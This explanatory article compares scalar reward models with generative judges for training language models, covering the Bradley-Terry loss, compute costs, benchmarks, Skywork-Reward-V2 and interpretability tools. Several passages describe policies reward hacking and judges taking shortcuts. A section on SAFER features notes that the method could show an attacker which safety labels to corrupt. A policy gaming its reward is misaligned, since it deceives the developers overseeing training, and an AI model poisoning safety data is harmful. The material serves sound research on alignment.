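# Scalar and generative reward models: numerical scores versus written judgements

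## How a reward model turns preferences into a training signal

A reward model evaluates responses in place of a human judge. Developers use reward models to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give answers that people prefer, and to choose among candidate answers once the model is in use. A reward model is usually a language model itself, and there are two main types. A scalar reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. A generative judge, which many papers call a generative reward model or GenRM, writes an assessment that ends with a verdict. The choice between them affects how easily people can check the judgements and what the model being trained learns from them.

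### Why people cannot do all the judging

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but a summary of a news story comes with no score. People could supply the number by hand, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged that prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead collected a small number of human judgements, trained a separate model to predict them, and used that model to supply the reward. On Atari games and simulated robots, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

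The contractors in those experiments watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one instead of scoring each clip, because Christiano and colleagues had found comparisons easier for people in some domains and just as useful for learning. *SLiC-HF* (2023), which trained models to summarise, also used comparisons, because raters are more reliable when they compare two summaries than when they rate one alone.

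For language models, the comparison becomes a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one a person preferred. The two responses can differ by very little. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes two one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat that differ only in the idea the cat illustrates, which is quantum superposition in the correct sentence and quantum entanglement in the wrong one. The label in that pair records factual correctness. Most training pairs use a looser standard, which is whether a paid labeler liked one response better than the other.

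*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended it to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Their labelers, about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking yields many labels, from 6 pairs for four responses to 36 for nine. But the labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy, and a reward model trained on them learns the tendencies of a particular group of people, including their disagreements.

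### One number per response

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that encodes the text up to that point. An output layer turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are used to choose the next token. To make a scalar reward model, engineers replace the output layer with a linear layer, which computes a single number as a weighted sum of the hidden state at the last token. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the most common way to build a reward model. The reward model keeps what the language model had learned about text, but it can't generate text without the output layer.

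Nobody tells the model what number a response deserves. The training data contain only choices, so the method needs a rule that connects numbers to choices, and the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players gives the chance that one beats the other. Training then adjusts the model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair it minimises the loss

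loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response),

where log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the model gives 2.1 to the response the labeler chose and 0.7 to the one she rejected. The gap is 1.4, so the model gives her choice a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4)), or about 0.80, and the loss is about 0.22. If she had chosen the other response, the same scores would give her choice a probability of 0.20 and a loss of 1.62, and the correction to the gap would be about four times as strong. Over many thousands of pairs, these corrections raise the scores of preferred responses and lower those of rejected ones.

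The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.1 and 100.7 would give the same probability and loss as 2.1 and 0.7, so the scale has no natural zero, and a score of 2.1 means little without another score to compare it with. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero themselves by shifting all scores so that responses written by their labelers average 0. The score also comes with no explanation. For the sentences about Schrödinger's cat, one scalar reward model gave 4.48 to the correct version, 4.47 to the wrong one and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong one. Liu and colleagues attributed the last score to length, but they had to infer this because the model outputs only a number.

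### Putting the score to work

Once trained, the reward model replaces the labelers. The language model being trained is called the policy. In each round of training, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, none with human labels.

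The reward in the loop is the score minus a penalty:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model assign to that response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy optimised hard enough against it can produce responses that score well without being better. Researchers call this reward hacking. Such responses are often ones the starting model would rarely have written, so the penalty discourages them.

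Best-of-N selection uses the same judge without training anything. A model writes N responses to a prompt, the judge scores each one, and only the top one goes to the user. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes another use, in which the judge filters or labels model-written examples before developers train on them. In all these settings, the downstream software repeatedly needs a number, or at least a ranking, so a judge that writes prose must have some way to provide one.

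### Judges that write

A generative judge keeps its text output layer. In the simplest case, it is an ordinary language model with no special training for judging, and a developer gives it instructions, a user's question and two responses. Lambert reproduces an influential set of instructions from MT-Bench, an evaluation of chat models. Following them, the model compares the responses for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, explains its comparison briefly, and finishes with a fixed code for A, B or a tie. The explanation is the critique, which describes what is good or bad in a response. The code is the verdict, which a simple program can extract.

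A pairwise judge sees two responses and picks one, while a pointwise judge scores each response on its own. Scalar reward models usually learn from pairs but are pointwise in use, since they score each response separately and the scores are compared afterwards. Pairwise judging is closer to what the labelers did, and in *SLiC-HF* it had a small advantage in predicting human preferences between summaries, with 73.2% accuracy against 71.3% for a pointwise reward model. But comparing 16 responses with one another takes 120 pairwise judgements instead of 16 pointwise scores, and the verdict can depend on which response comes first. Training a policy also often requires a reward for a single response, with no other response to compare it to.

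Generative judges can be pointwise too. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes principles suited to the question, then a critique based on them, and gives each response a score from 1 to 10. A program extracts the scores from the text. Because the text is randomly sampled, a second run on the same responses can produce different principles and scores. The DeepSeek team therefore runs the judge up to 32 times and adds up the scores, which gives a much finer scale than ten steps. Repeated runs don't help with a scalar reward model, because it returns the same number each time.

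Some designs fall between the bare number and the full critique. In 2023, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* compared a standard scalar reward model with one that answered in words such as "Yes" or "No". *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) derives a graded score from such an answer. The method gives the model a problem and a proposed solution, adds the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and uses the probability the model assigns to the token "Yes" as the score. This judge has the output layer of a generative model but writes no critique. In a fuller version, the model first writes a step-by-step check of the solution, and the score is the probability of "Yes" after that check, averaged over 32 separately written checks.

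In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution prices the bundle at $8, ignoring the word "each". In its written check, the generative model calculates $20 less 20%, or $16, marks the step as incorrect and ends with "No". Its averaged score for the solution was 0.0015, while a scalar model gave it 0.999. Zhang and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their method, so it is weak evidence of how often the two designs disagree like this.

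In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) do the same with pairs. Their model reads two responses and predicts the token "A" or "B". To score a single new response, they generate a reference response, compare the two in both orders, and average the two probabilities that the new response wins, which gives a score between 0 and 1. Another hybrid, which Wu (2025) calls semi-scalar in *Sailing by the Stars*, is one model with two output layers. The usual layer writes a critique, and a linear layer returns a number.

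A scalar reward model and a judge that answers with one letter learn much the same thing from a preference pair. If the judge may answer only "A" or "B", the probability of "A" is 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_A − z_B))), where z_A and z_B are the raw scores that the output layer gives the two tokens. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with token scores in place of rewards. Wang and colleagues train with label smoothing, which leaves a little of the target probability on the wrong letter, and prove that their loss then equals the Bradley-Terry loss plus a term that discourages very large gaps between the two scores. Unlike the scalar model, the judge reads both responses together and could be made to write something before it answers.

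### Training the judge on its verdicts

Developers can train a generative judge to imitate good critiques, as Zhang and colleagues did with written checks of mathematical solutions. However, critiques are expensive when people write them. Developers can instead use reinforcement learning with existing preference labels, which trains the judge in place of the policy.

In DeepSeek-GRM's training, for example, the judge reads a prompt with its responses and writes its principles, critique and scores. A program extracts the scores and compares them with the label. The judge receives a reward of +1 if the response labelled best has the highest score outright, and −1 otherwise, including when there is a tie. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for several attempts at the same case, and makes the text of the better attempts more likely. After many rounds, the judge writes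 the kind of text that tends to end in the right verdict. A judge trained to reason at length before its verdict is often called a reasoning reward model.

This is outcome-only training, which rewards a critique for reaching the right verdict but not for sound reasoning. In the earlier example of the two sentences about Schrödinger's cat, a critique that catches the confusion of entanglement with superposition earns +1, and so does a critique that prefers the correct sentence because it reads more smoothly. Training favours careful reading only to the extent that it picks the right winner more often than shallow reading does, which it should over a large and varied set of pairs.

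While preparing data for DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues sometimes told the judge in advance which response was best, then kept the outputs whose scores agreed. The judge took shortcuts in some of the resulting critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. The team saw this as a reason to use reinforcement learning, where the judge has to find the best response without the hint, although the reward still depends only on the scores.

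### What the standard tests measure

Researchers usually test a judge on preference pairs it has not seen. Its outcome accuracy is the share of pairs on which its verdict matches the label, and random guessing gives 50%. Outcome accuracy measures only the verdict, not the quality of any critique the judge writes.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests judges on pairs of responses covering ordinary chat, chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code. The safety pairs include harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the judge should rate an answer above a refusal. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects small errors and whether it is swayed by style. Liu and colleagues mostly had the same model write both responses, with an error in one, and prepared each response in three styles, from concise to long and heavily formatted. The hardest comparisons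 pair a plain correct response with a more elaborate wrong one.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests helpfulness and harmlessness across 49 kinds of real-world request, 37 of them for helpfulness according to *RM-R1* (2025). It includes best-of-N selection as well as pairs. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) uses difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and labels the pairs by objective correctness instead of taste. It has 350 pairs, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), and the judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped.

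Scores on these tests become outdated quickly. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench in 2024, while the newer models in *JudgeProfile* (2026) score well above chance on it. RewardBench already has a harder successor, RewardBench 2. *UXBench Pro* (2026) describes it as a response to contamination and ceiling effects, built from new human prompts.

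## The case for numerical scores

The main argument for scalar reward models is that they use less compute per judgement than generative ones, which matters when training requires many judgements. For example, each step of preference training for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, a language model released in December 2025, produced 2,048 responses to judge, 16 for each of 128 prompts. Builders of scalar models also value getting a finely graded score that is the same each time a response is judged.

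### What each judgement costs

A scalar reward model scores a response in one forward pass through the network, which processes all the tokens in parallel. A generative judge also reads the response in one pass, but it then needs another pass for every token it writes. These later passes must run one after another because each token depends on the ones before it. For this reason, *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) says that scalar scoring takes considerably less computation than generating text.

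Suppose a developer wants to rank 16 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A scalar model makes 16,000 forward passes and generates no text. A pairwise judge that compares every pair makes 120 judgements per prompt, or 120,000 in all. At 500 tokens per judgement, it generates 60 million tokens.

Comparing every pair of responses requires many calls to the judge. The judge can instead score each response on its own, or compare each one with a few fixed "anchor" responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a third scheme, which arranges the 16 responses in a ring and compares each only with the next. The NVIDIA team ran every comparison twice, switching the order of the two responses.

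| Scheme | Judgements per prompt | Judgements in total | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 16 | 16,000 | none |
| Judge, all pairs | 120 | 120,000 | 60 million |
| Judge, all pairs in both orders | 240 | 240,000 | 120 million |
| Judge, two anchors | 32 | 32,000 | 16 million |
| Judge, ring in both orders | 32 | 32,000 | 16 million |
| Judge, each response singly | 16 | 16,000 | 8 million |
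| Judge, each response singly, 32 runs | 512 | 512,000 | 256 million |

Reading also takes computation. If a prompt has 100 tokens and a response has 400, the scalar model reads 8 million tokens. A judge of the same size that scores responses singly reads the same 8 million and writes another 8 million. If reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one, this judge does only twice the arithmetic, but it takes much longer because it writes tokens one at a time. The all-pairs judge reads 108 million tokens and writes 60 million, which is 21 times the scalar model's total. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at orders of magnitude. That is fair for long reasoning, many comparisons or a large judge, but not for one short critique per response. Large judges are common, though. NVIDIA's has 235 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make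 up a model, while many scalar models have 8 billion or fewer.

The schemes that make fewer comparisons also lose information. In the ring, a response's reward depends on comparisons with two other responses instead of 15. An anchor that is much worse than all 16 responses loses every comparison, so it does little to separate them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which follows a similar recipe, went back to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal. NVIDIA accepts these drawbacks because it reads recent work as showing that generative judges generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder for a policy to exploit. Some mixed designs generate a critique only when a quick verdict is uncertain, which saves some of the computation.

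### Graded scores that repeat

A scalar reward model gives the same response to the same prompt the same score every time. The DeepSeek team considered this a weakness, because running the model again adds nothing, but it is convenient for someone monitoring a training run. If the average reward on a fixed set of prompts rises between Monday and Friday, the responses have changed, because the reward model has not. Scalar models also don't require anyone to write judging instructions. The drawback is that a scalar model repeats its mistakes too, and averaging repeated scores does not remove them.

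Fine grading matters because many training algorithms compare each response's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a scalar model gives four responses 2.1, 1.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The average is 1.25, so training favours the first two, the first slightly more, and discourages the others. A judge with a five-point scale might give the same responses 4, 4, 4 and 3, and training would then treat the first three as equally good. If all four got a 4, the policy would learn nothing from that prompt. Turning verdicts into usable rewards therefore takes extra steps, such as the tiebreaker in *Nemotron 3 Nano*.

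In early 2024, Nathan Lambert worried in his newsletter, Interconnects, about training on judges with no scalar output. His post, *Why reward models are key for alignment*, called the gradations of a scalar reward a "huge performance win" for reinforcement learning. He saw the same weakness in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, because it pushes every response fully into "good" or "bad". But he expected generative reward models to match or surpass scalar ones in the long term.

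Lambert has since changed his view of how useful generative judges are more than his view of how accurate they are. In the September 2026 edition of his book, he treats reinforcement learning with rubrics, which relies on language models as judges, as an established way to improve skills such as scientific reasoning. He also thinks most developers don't need to train their own judge, since the leading language models already get extensive training in judging. But he still ranks generative judges below other reward models on the standard tests. In *Lecture 2* of his course, he calls this an "evaluation/utility mismatch" because developers widely use the judges, which are cheaper to set up, despite their lower scores. The original worry is also weaker now that many judges, including NVIDIA's, end with numerical scores.

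Fine gradations are useful only if they track quality, and a test in Lambert's newsletter post suggests that they may not always do so. He used a publicly available reward model to score a sentence as he added each word. The unfinished "I love to walk the dog, what do you" scored 2.377, and adding "like?" to complete the question lowered the score to 1.298. He could see no clear reason for the pattern.

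When every response has a score, some training methods require little more than sorting. In rejection sampling, a developer generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, scores them all, and trains the model further on the best. She can keep the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses overall. The second option is riskier because Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable across prompts, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF*. The reward model is trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so selecting by overall score can fill the training set with easy prompts and leave others out. Best-of-N selection and group-based reinforcement learning avoid this problem because they only compare responses to the same prompt.

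### Skywork-Reward-V2: 26 million pairs and a small model

Scalar models can also absorb a great deal of human preference data. On its alignment blog, OpenAI contrasts them with rubric-based judges, which developers calibrate against only a small set of human preferences. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious public attempt to use this advantage with *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of eight scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. All use the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The team focused on the data because it had found little real progress among open reward models. Of the top 20 on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

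The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the examples, and many labels were unreliable. In the first stage, fewer than 20 trained annotators checked pairs against guidelines that language models had drafted for each one. The annotators could use search engines and chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team then trained a scalar model, found human-checked pairs it got wrong, and pulled similar pairs from the public pool. A group of language models labelled these pairs, using similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

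The second stage involved no people. The language models and two reward models from the first stage, one trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the remaining data. This left 26 million pairs for training. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs over roughly nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each.

The best model trained on only the 26 million pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 across seven tests of reward models. The previous best open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8, which was lower than the 75.2 of Skywork's 1.7-billion-parameter model. An experimental version of the 8-billion model was also trained on the 14 million discarded pairs, with the labels reversed, and averaged 88.6. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also found that scalar models outperformed generative judges at 7 to 8 billion parameters. However,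 the scalar models improved little when scaled up to 70 billion, while the judges improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

The gains carried over to training. After supervised fine-tuning, the policy, Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 33.2 on four chat tests. Reinforcement learning with an older Skywork scalar model of the same size lowered the average to 31.6, so training on a poor scalar reward can evidently be worse than skipping reinforcement learning. Training with the new model raised the average to 40.9.

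The team's ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method at a time, show how much depended on the quality of the data:

- In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs brought no improvement over the small starting set. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to overtake the previous best 70-billion one.
- Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points in the first round, against 2.3 points for filtering by people.
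- Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses added 0.4 points. With the drafted guidelines they added 1.1, and with search engines and other tools as well, 3.2.
- After eight rounds, the version with human guidance stood at 83 and a fully automatic one at about 74.

More data helped once the team had curated it, with the largest gains in the second stage. The comparisons of annotation methods are less well supported than the overall result because most of them cover only the first round.

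Liu and colleagues present their results as a win over generative judges, but the comparison isn't a clean test of the two designs. Wu and colleagues trained their own judge on 20,000 examples, an amount they chose to match earlier work, while Liu and colleagues trained Skywork on more than a thousand times as many. Generative models also labelled much of Skywork's data. When the team combined those labelling models into a single judge, it averaged 86.0 and beat the best scalar model on the two tests that focus on objective correctness. Skywork is better evidence for a division of labour, in which people and large models judge the examples once and a small scalar model then reproduces most of their judgement with far less labour and computation.

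### Length and style as shortcuts

The usual objection to scalar models is that a good score may rest on the wrong features. Wang and colleagues name two: response length and agreement with the user's existing beliefs. Longer answers are often more complete, so labelers pick them more often, and length is much easier to detect than a factual error. The Bradley-Terry loss rewards reliance on any feature that predicts the labels. Noisy labels make this worse. In the Skywork team's early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to produce models that relied on features such as text format.

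RM-Bench measures how style affects a reward model's accuracy. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters chose the right answer in 88.9% of comparisons when that answer had the more elaborate style, and in 71.9% when the styles matched. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, accuracy fell to 42.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The builders first answer the criticism with better data. On the same three kinds of comparison, the new 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama scored 97.0%, 95.0% and 86.5%, so most of the weakness came from the training set and not from the scalar design. Better data did not fix every model, though. An equally large model based on Qwen3 and trained on the same pairs scored only 70.1% on the hardest comparisons, and the smallest model scored 54.8%. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern across open models, with scalar models ahead on the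 easy comparisons and behind on the hard ones, as one would expect if they rely on style. However, their main results leave out the Llama-based Skywork model, which does better on RM-Bench than any judge they list.

Their second reply is that developers can test for shortcuts before training begins. They can hold style constant, as RM-Bench does, or change one suspect feature and see whether the verdict changes. When the Skywork team removed or swapped personal details such as ages and birth dates, its reward models still chose the right response in more than 99% of pairs. If a policy grows wordy anyway, developers can correct for length outside the reward model. NVIDIA did this with its generative judge because responses were getting longer there too, mostly in reasoning that the judge was not shown. Adding reward terms that favoured shorter responses cut verbosity by 30% without loss of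 accuracy.

Such tests cover only the features that someone thought to vary, but training can reinforce any feature that raises a policy's score. To find the features these tests miss, developers need tools that explain individual scores.

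## What a score conceals and what analysis can recover

Critics often call scalar reward models black boxes. From the score alone, a developer can't tell what a model tends to reward across thousands of responses, and a person whose answer lost to another can't tell why it lost. Since 2024 researchers have built tools for both purposes, but so far the tools help developers more.

### Why the number cannot explain itself

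Suppose a reward model's score is helpfulness minus harm, and a user asks how to lose weight before a wedding. One response sets out a detailed diet that includes several days without food. Its helpfulness is 3 and its harm is 2, so it scores 1. Another response suggests eating more vegetables. Its helpfulness is 1 and its harm is 0, so it also scores 1. Someone who sees only the scores would think the two responses were equally good. They couldn't work out the helpfulness and harm of either response, because the score is 1 whenever helpfulness exceeds harm by 1.

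In a reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the final layer reduces the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state to one weighted sum. The hidden state can therefore vary in 4,095 independent ways without changing the score. Some information is lost earlier, when developers turn ratings into preference labels. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. A generative judge's final score has the same defects, but the judge also writes a critique, which may or may not give the real reasons for the verdict.

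The size of a score is also hard to interpret. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, and the zero can even differ from one prompt to the next. Let c(x) be any amount that depends on the prompt x but not on the response, and add it to every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

Both scores in a pair shift by the same amount, so neither the gap between them nor the loss changes. The table below uses invented scores, with c = 5 for the first prompt and c = −2 for the second.

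| Prompt | Response | Original score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make a pipe bomb? | Refusal | 3 | 8 |
| How do I make a pipe bomb? | Instructions | −1 | 4 |
| What are some synonyms for "beautiful"? | Good list | 2 | 0 |
| What are some synonyms for "beautiful"? | Poor list | 1 | −1 |

With the original scores, a developer could treat everything below 0 as harmful. After the shift, the bomb instructions score higher than the good list of synonyms, and the same cut-off rejects the poor list instead. Both sets of scores fit the labelers' choices equally well and give the same loss, so no fixed score means "harmful" in a model trained this way.

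The offset does no damage when the score trains a policy. With the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), and the two factors cancel. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use the same relation in reverse to work out which reward would turn one language model into another, and their formula leaves c(x) free. The offset matters to people who read a score on its own, for example to block every response below some threshold.

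### What a model rewards in general

Scalar models take so little compute to run that researchers can test them far more exhaustively than models that write their judgements. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) took ten leading open reward models and scored every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 128,000 candidate answers for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. The average score was −30.4 in one model and 16.6 in another, so raw scores from different models are not comparable.

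The rankings were more informative. Of two models from the same developer, the one based on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first and the one based on Llama ranked "freedom" first. At the bottom, the Gemma model had mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model had mostly broken code. Both also ranked words for minority groups, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals", near the bottom. Christian and colleagues think the training data is the likely cause. Such words appear disproportionately in responses that labelers rejected as unsafe, and the models may have learned to penalise the words themselves.

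To compare the models with people, the team used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two Wikipedia topics and choose which to rank higher. About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among more than 7,000 topics. "Black people" ranked around 203rd with the users and 6,591st on average with the models. "Human sexual activity" fell from 45th to 5,913th. The site's users are not a representative sample, and they see pictures alongside the topics, so small differences in rank mean little, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 6,000 places.

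When the question asked for the "best" thing, all ten models scored common words higher, but only two still did after the team adjusted for how positive each word was. When it asked for the "worst" thing, eight still did after the same adjustment. On average, scores also varied more among positive words when the question was positive, and more among negative words when it was negative. Developers normally ask labelers which response is better, so they may be training models that distinguish poorly among bad responses, where safety can depend on fine distinctions.

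Reward models usually score paragraphs rather than one-word answers, and it remains unclear how much of these biases a policy picks up in training. The contrast between love and freedom held up well, though, in a 2026 follow-up by Christian and colleagues, which used word lists compiled by psychologists. Models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than models based on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The difference persisted when the team trained its own reward models from both base models with identical data and settings. It was already present in the base models' word probabilities before any reward training. A developer who chooses a base model for its accuracy therefore also chooses some of its values, which an accuracy test would not reveal.

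Token search only requires running a model many times, without access to its internals. It is good for finding general tendencies, including ones nobody thought to test for, but it can't show why a particular two-paragraph answer lost to another.

### Reading the hidden state

Helpfulness and harm may still be separate in the hidden state, before the last layer combines them. Researchers can check by keeping the reward model fixed and training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a response from the hidden state alone. If the probe can distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones, the hidden state contains that information. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced MRMBench, a benchmark with six probing tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

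One reward model based on Llama 3.1 averaged 79.6% on the easier version of the test, which has two labels per task, and 67.0% on the harder version, which has three. A baseline built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, reached 75.2% and 62.0%, so much of what the probes detect probably comes from the underlying language model. No reward model did best on every task. The averages may also overstate the models' performance, because five models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which is probably what a classifier would get by always choosing the more common label.

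Probe accuracy is some evidence of a reward model's usefulness. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on different amounts of data and used each to train a policy. The correlation between the probe's accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8 on all six qualities. But a probe can't show that the score uses the information the probe detects, since the final layer might give that information no weight.

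Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, starts from the score instead. The score is a weighted sum of the hidden state, and the hidden state is the sum of what each part of the network adds to it. The score therefore splits exactly into contributions:

score = w·h₀ + Σ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b.

Here w is the list of weights in the final layer, h₀ is the initial encoding of the last token, aₗ and mₗ are what the two parts of layer l add, and b is a constant. A model with 32 layers has 65 contributions, plus the constant.

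An exact breakdown of a score does not fully explain it, as Nadaf's own test shows. He took a component's output for the rejected response, substituted it into the calculation for the preferred response, and measured how far the score moved. If the breakdown revealed causes, components with large contributions would have had large effects. Across about 695 preference pairs per model, the average correlation between contribution and effect was −0.256 for a Skywork scalar model and −0.027 for ArmoRM, another open reward model. When one component changes, the others may compensate, so its share of the sum does not reliably predict how the score would change without it.

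The components also have no meaning that a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder can find units that do. It is a small network that rebuilds each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary. Using only a few at a time tends to make each entry represent a recognisable kind of content. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 entries, or features, of which 64 could be active at once.

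Shi and colleagues first trained two reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 preference pairs about safety. For each feature they then calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are its total activity in the preferred and rejected responses, and C keeps rarely active features from dominating the ranking. GPT-4o examined the texts in which the top features were active and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The team kept the 32 features that got a 5. In a separate check on 500 random features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time.

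To test the features, the team used them to find the training pairs with the clearest safety signal, swapped the labels on those pairs and trained a new reward model. The table shows the smaller model's RewardBench results.

| Labels swapped | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 5% of pairs, at random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| 5% of pairs, chosen by the gap in reward scores | 77.7% | 57.5% |
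| 5% of pairs, chosen by safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Swapping the labels of pairs chosen by their features damaged safety the most and left chat ability intact. Swapping just 0.5% of labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1%. An attacker could use this method to decide which labels to corrupt, but it can also repair a dataset. Removing the 4% of pairs with the weakest safety signal raised safety accuracy to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one.

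These experiments are good evidence that the features identify the data from which a reward model learns about safety. They are weaker evidence about individual scores, because the team changed the training labels but never switched a feature on or off. The verbal descriptions of the features may also be inaccurate. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harm, but the feature's positive value of s means it was more active in the responses labelers preferred. It may be active whenever a response discusses harm, including in refusals.

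### Scores with labelled parts

Developers can also build the parts into the model from the start. ArmoRM, the model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 19 outputs, or heads, instead of one. Each head learns to predict a rating from an existing dataset, such as helpfulness, truthfulness or verbosity. A second small network reads the prompt and assigns each head a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The idea is that safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites dangerous answers and for little in a maths problem. The final score is

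score = Σ gᵢ(x) · (rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity),

where rᵢ is the output of head i, gᵢ(x) is its weight for prompt x, and r_verbosity is the output of the verbosity head. Most of the heads tended to rise with verbosity, so the team chose each λᵢ to bring that correlation to zero on a reference dataset.

Wang and colleagues wanted people to be able to see when a score was based on the wrong things. If 60% of a high score came from length and 40% from helpfulness, a developer could see this and remove length from the calculation. ArmoRM did not lose accuracy, scoring 89.0 on RewardBench compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model from which the team built it. The heads also avoid the free-offset problem because they learn absolute ratings. Adding a constant to a head's output would make its predictions wrong, and training would correct the error.

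In the model's documentation, Wang, Xiong and colleagues work through the scoring of a list of synonyms for "beautiful". The helpfulness head predicted 2.8, close to the dataset's rating of 3. But the largest weight in the final score, 0.20, went to a head called "code-complexity", although the question didn't involve code. Verbosity came next with −0.11, followed by instruction following with 0.08. The network that sets the weights is trained on preference pairs to choose accurately, whether or not the weights make sense to a reader. Readers can check the arithmetic, but it doesn't explain what was good about the list.

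An independent audit in 2026 tested how well each head alone predicts human preferences. A head passed if it scored the preferred response higher in at least 65% of pairs, with a clear and statistically reliable gap in scores. Only 1 of the 19 heads passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot replies, but 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset with separate ratings for five qualities.

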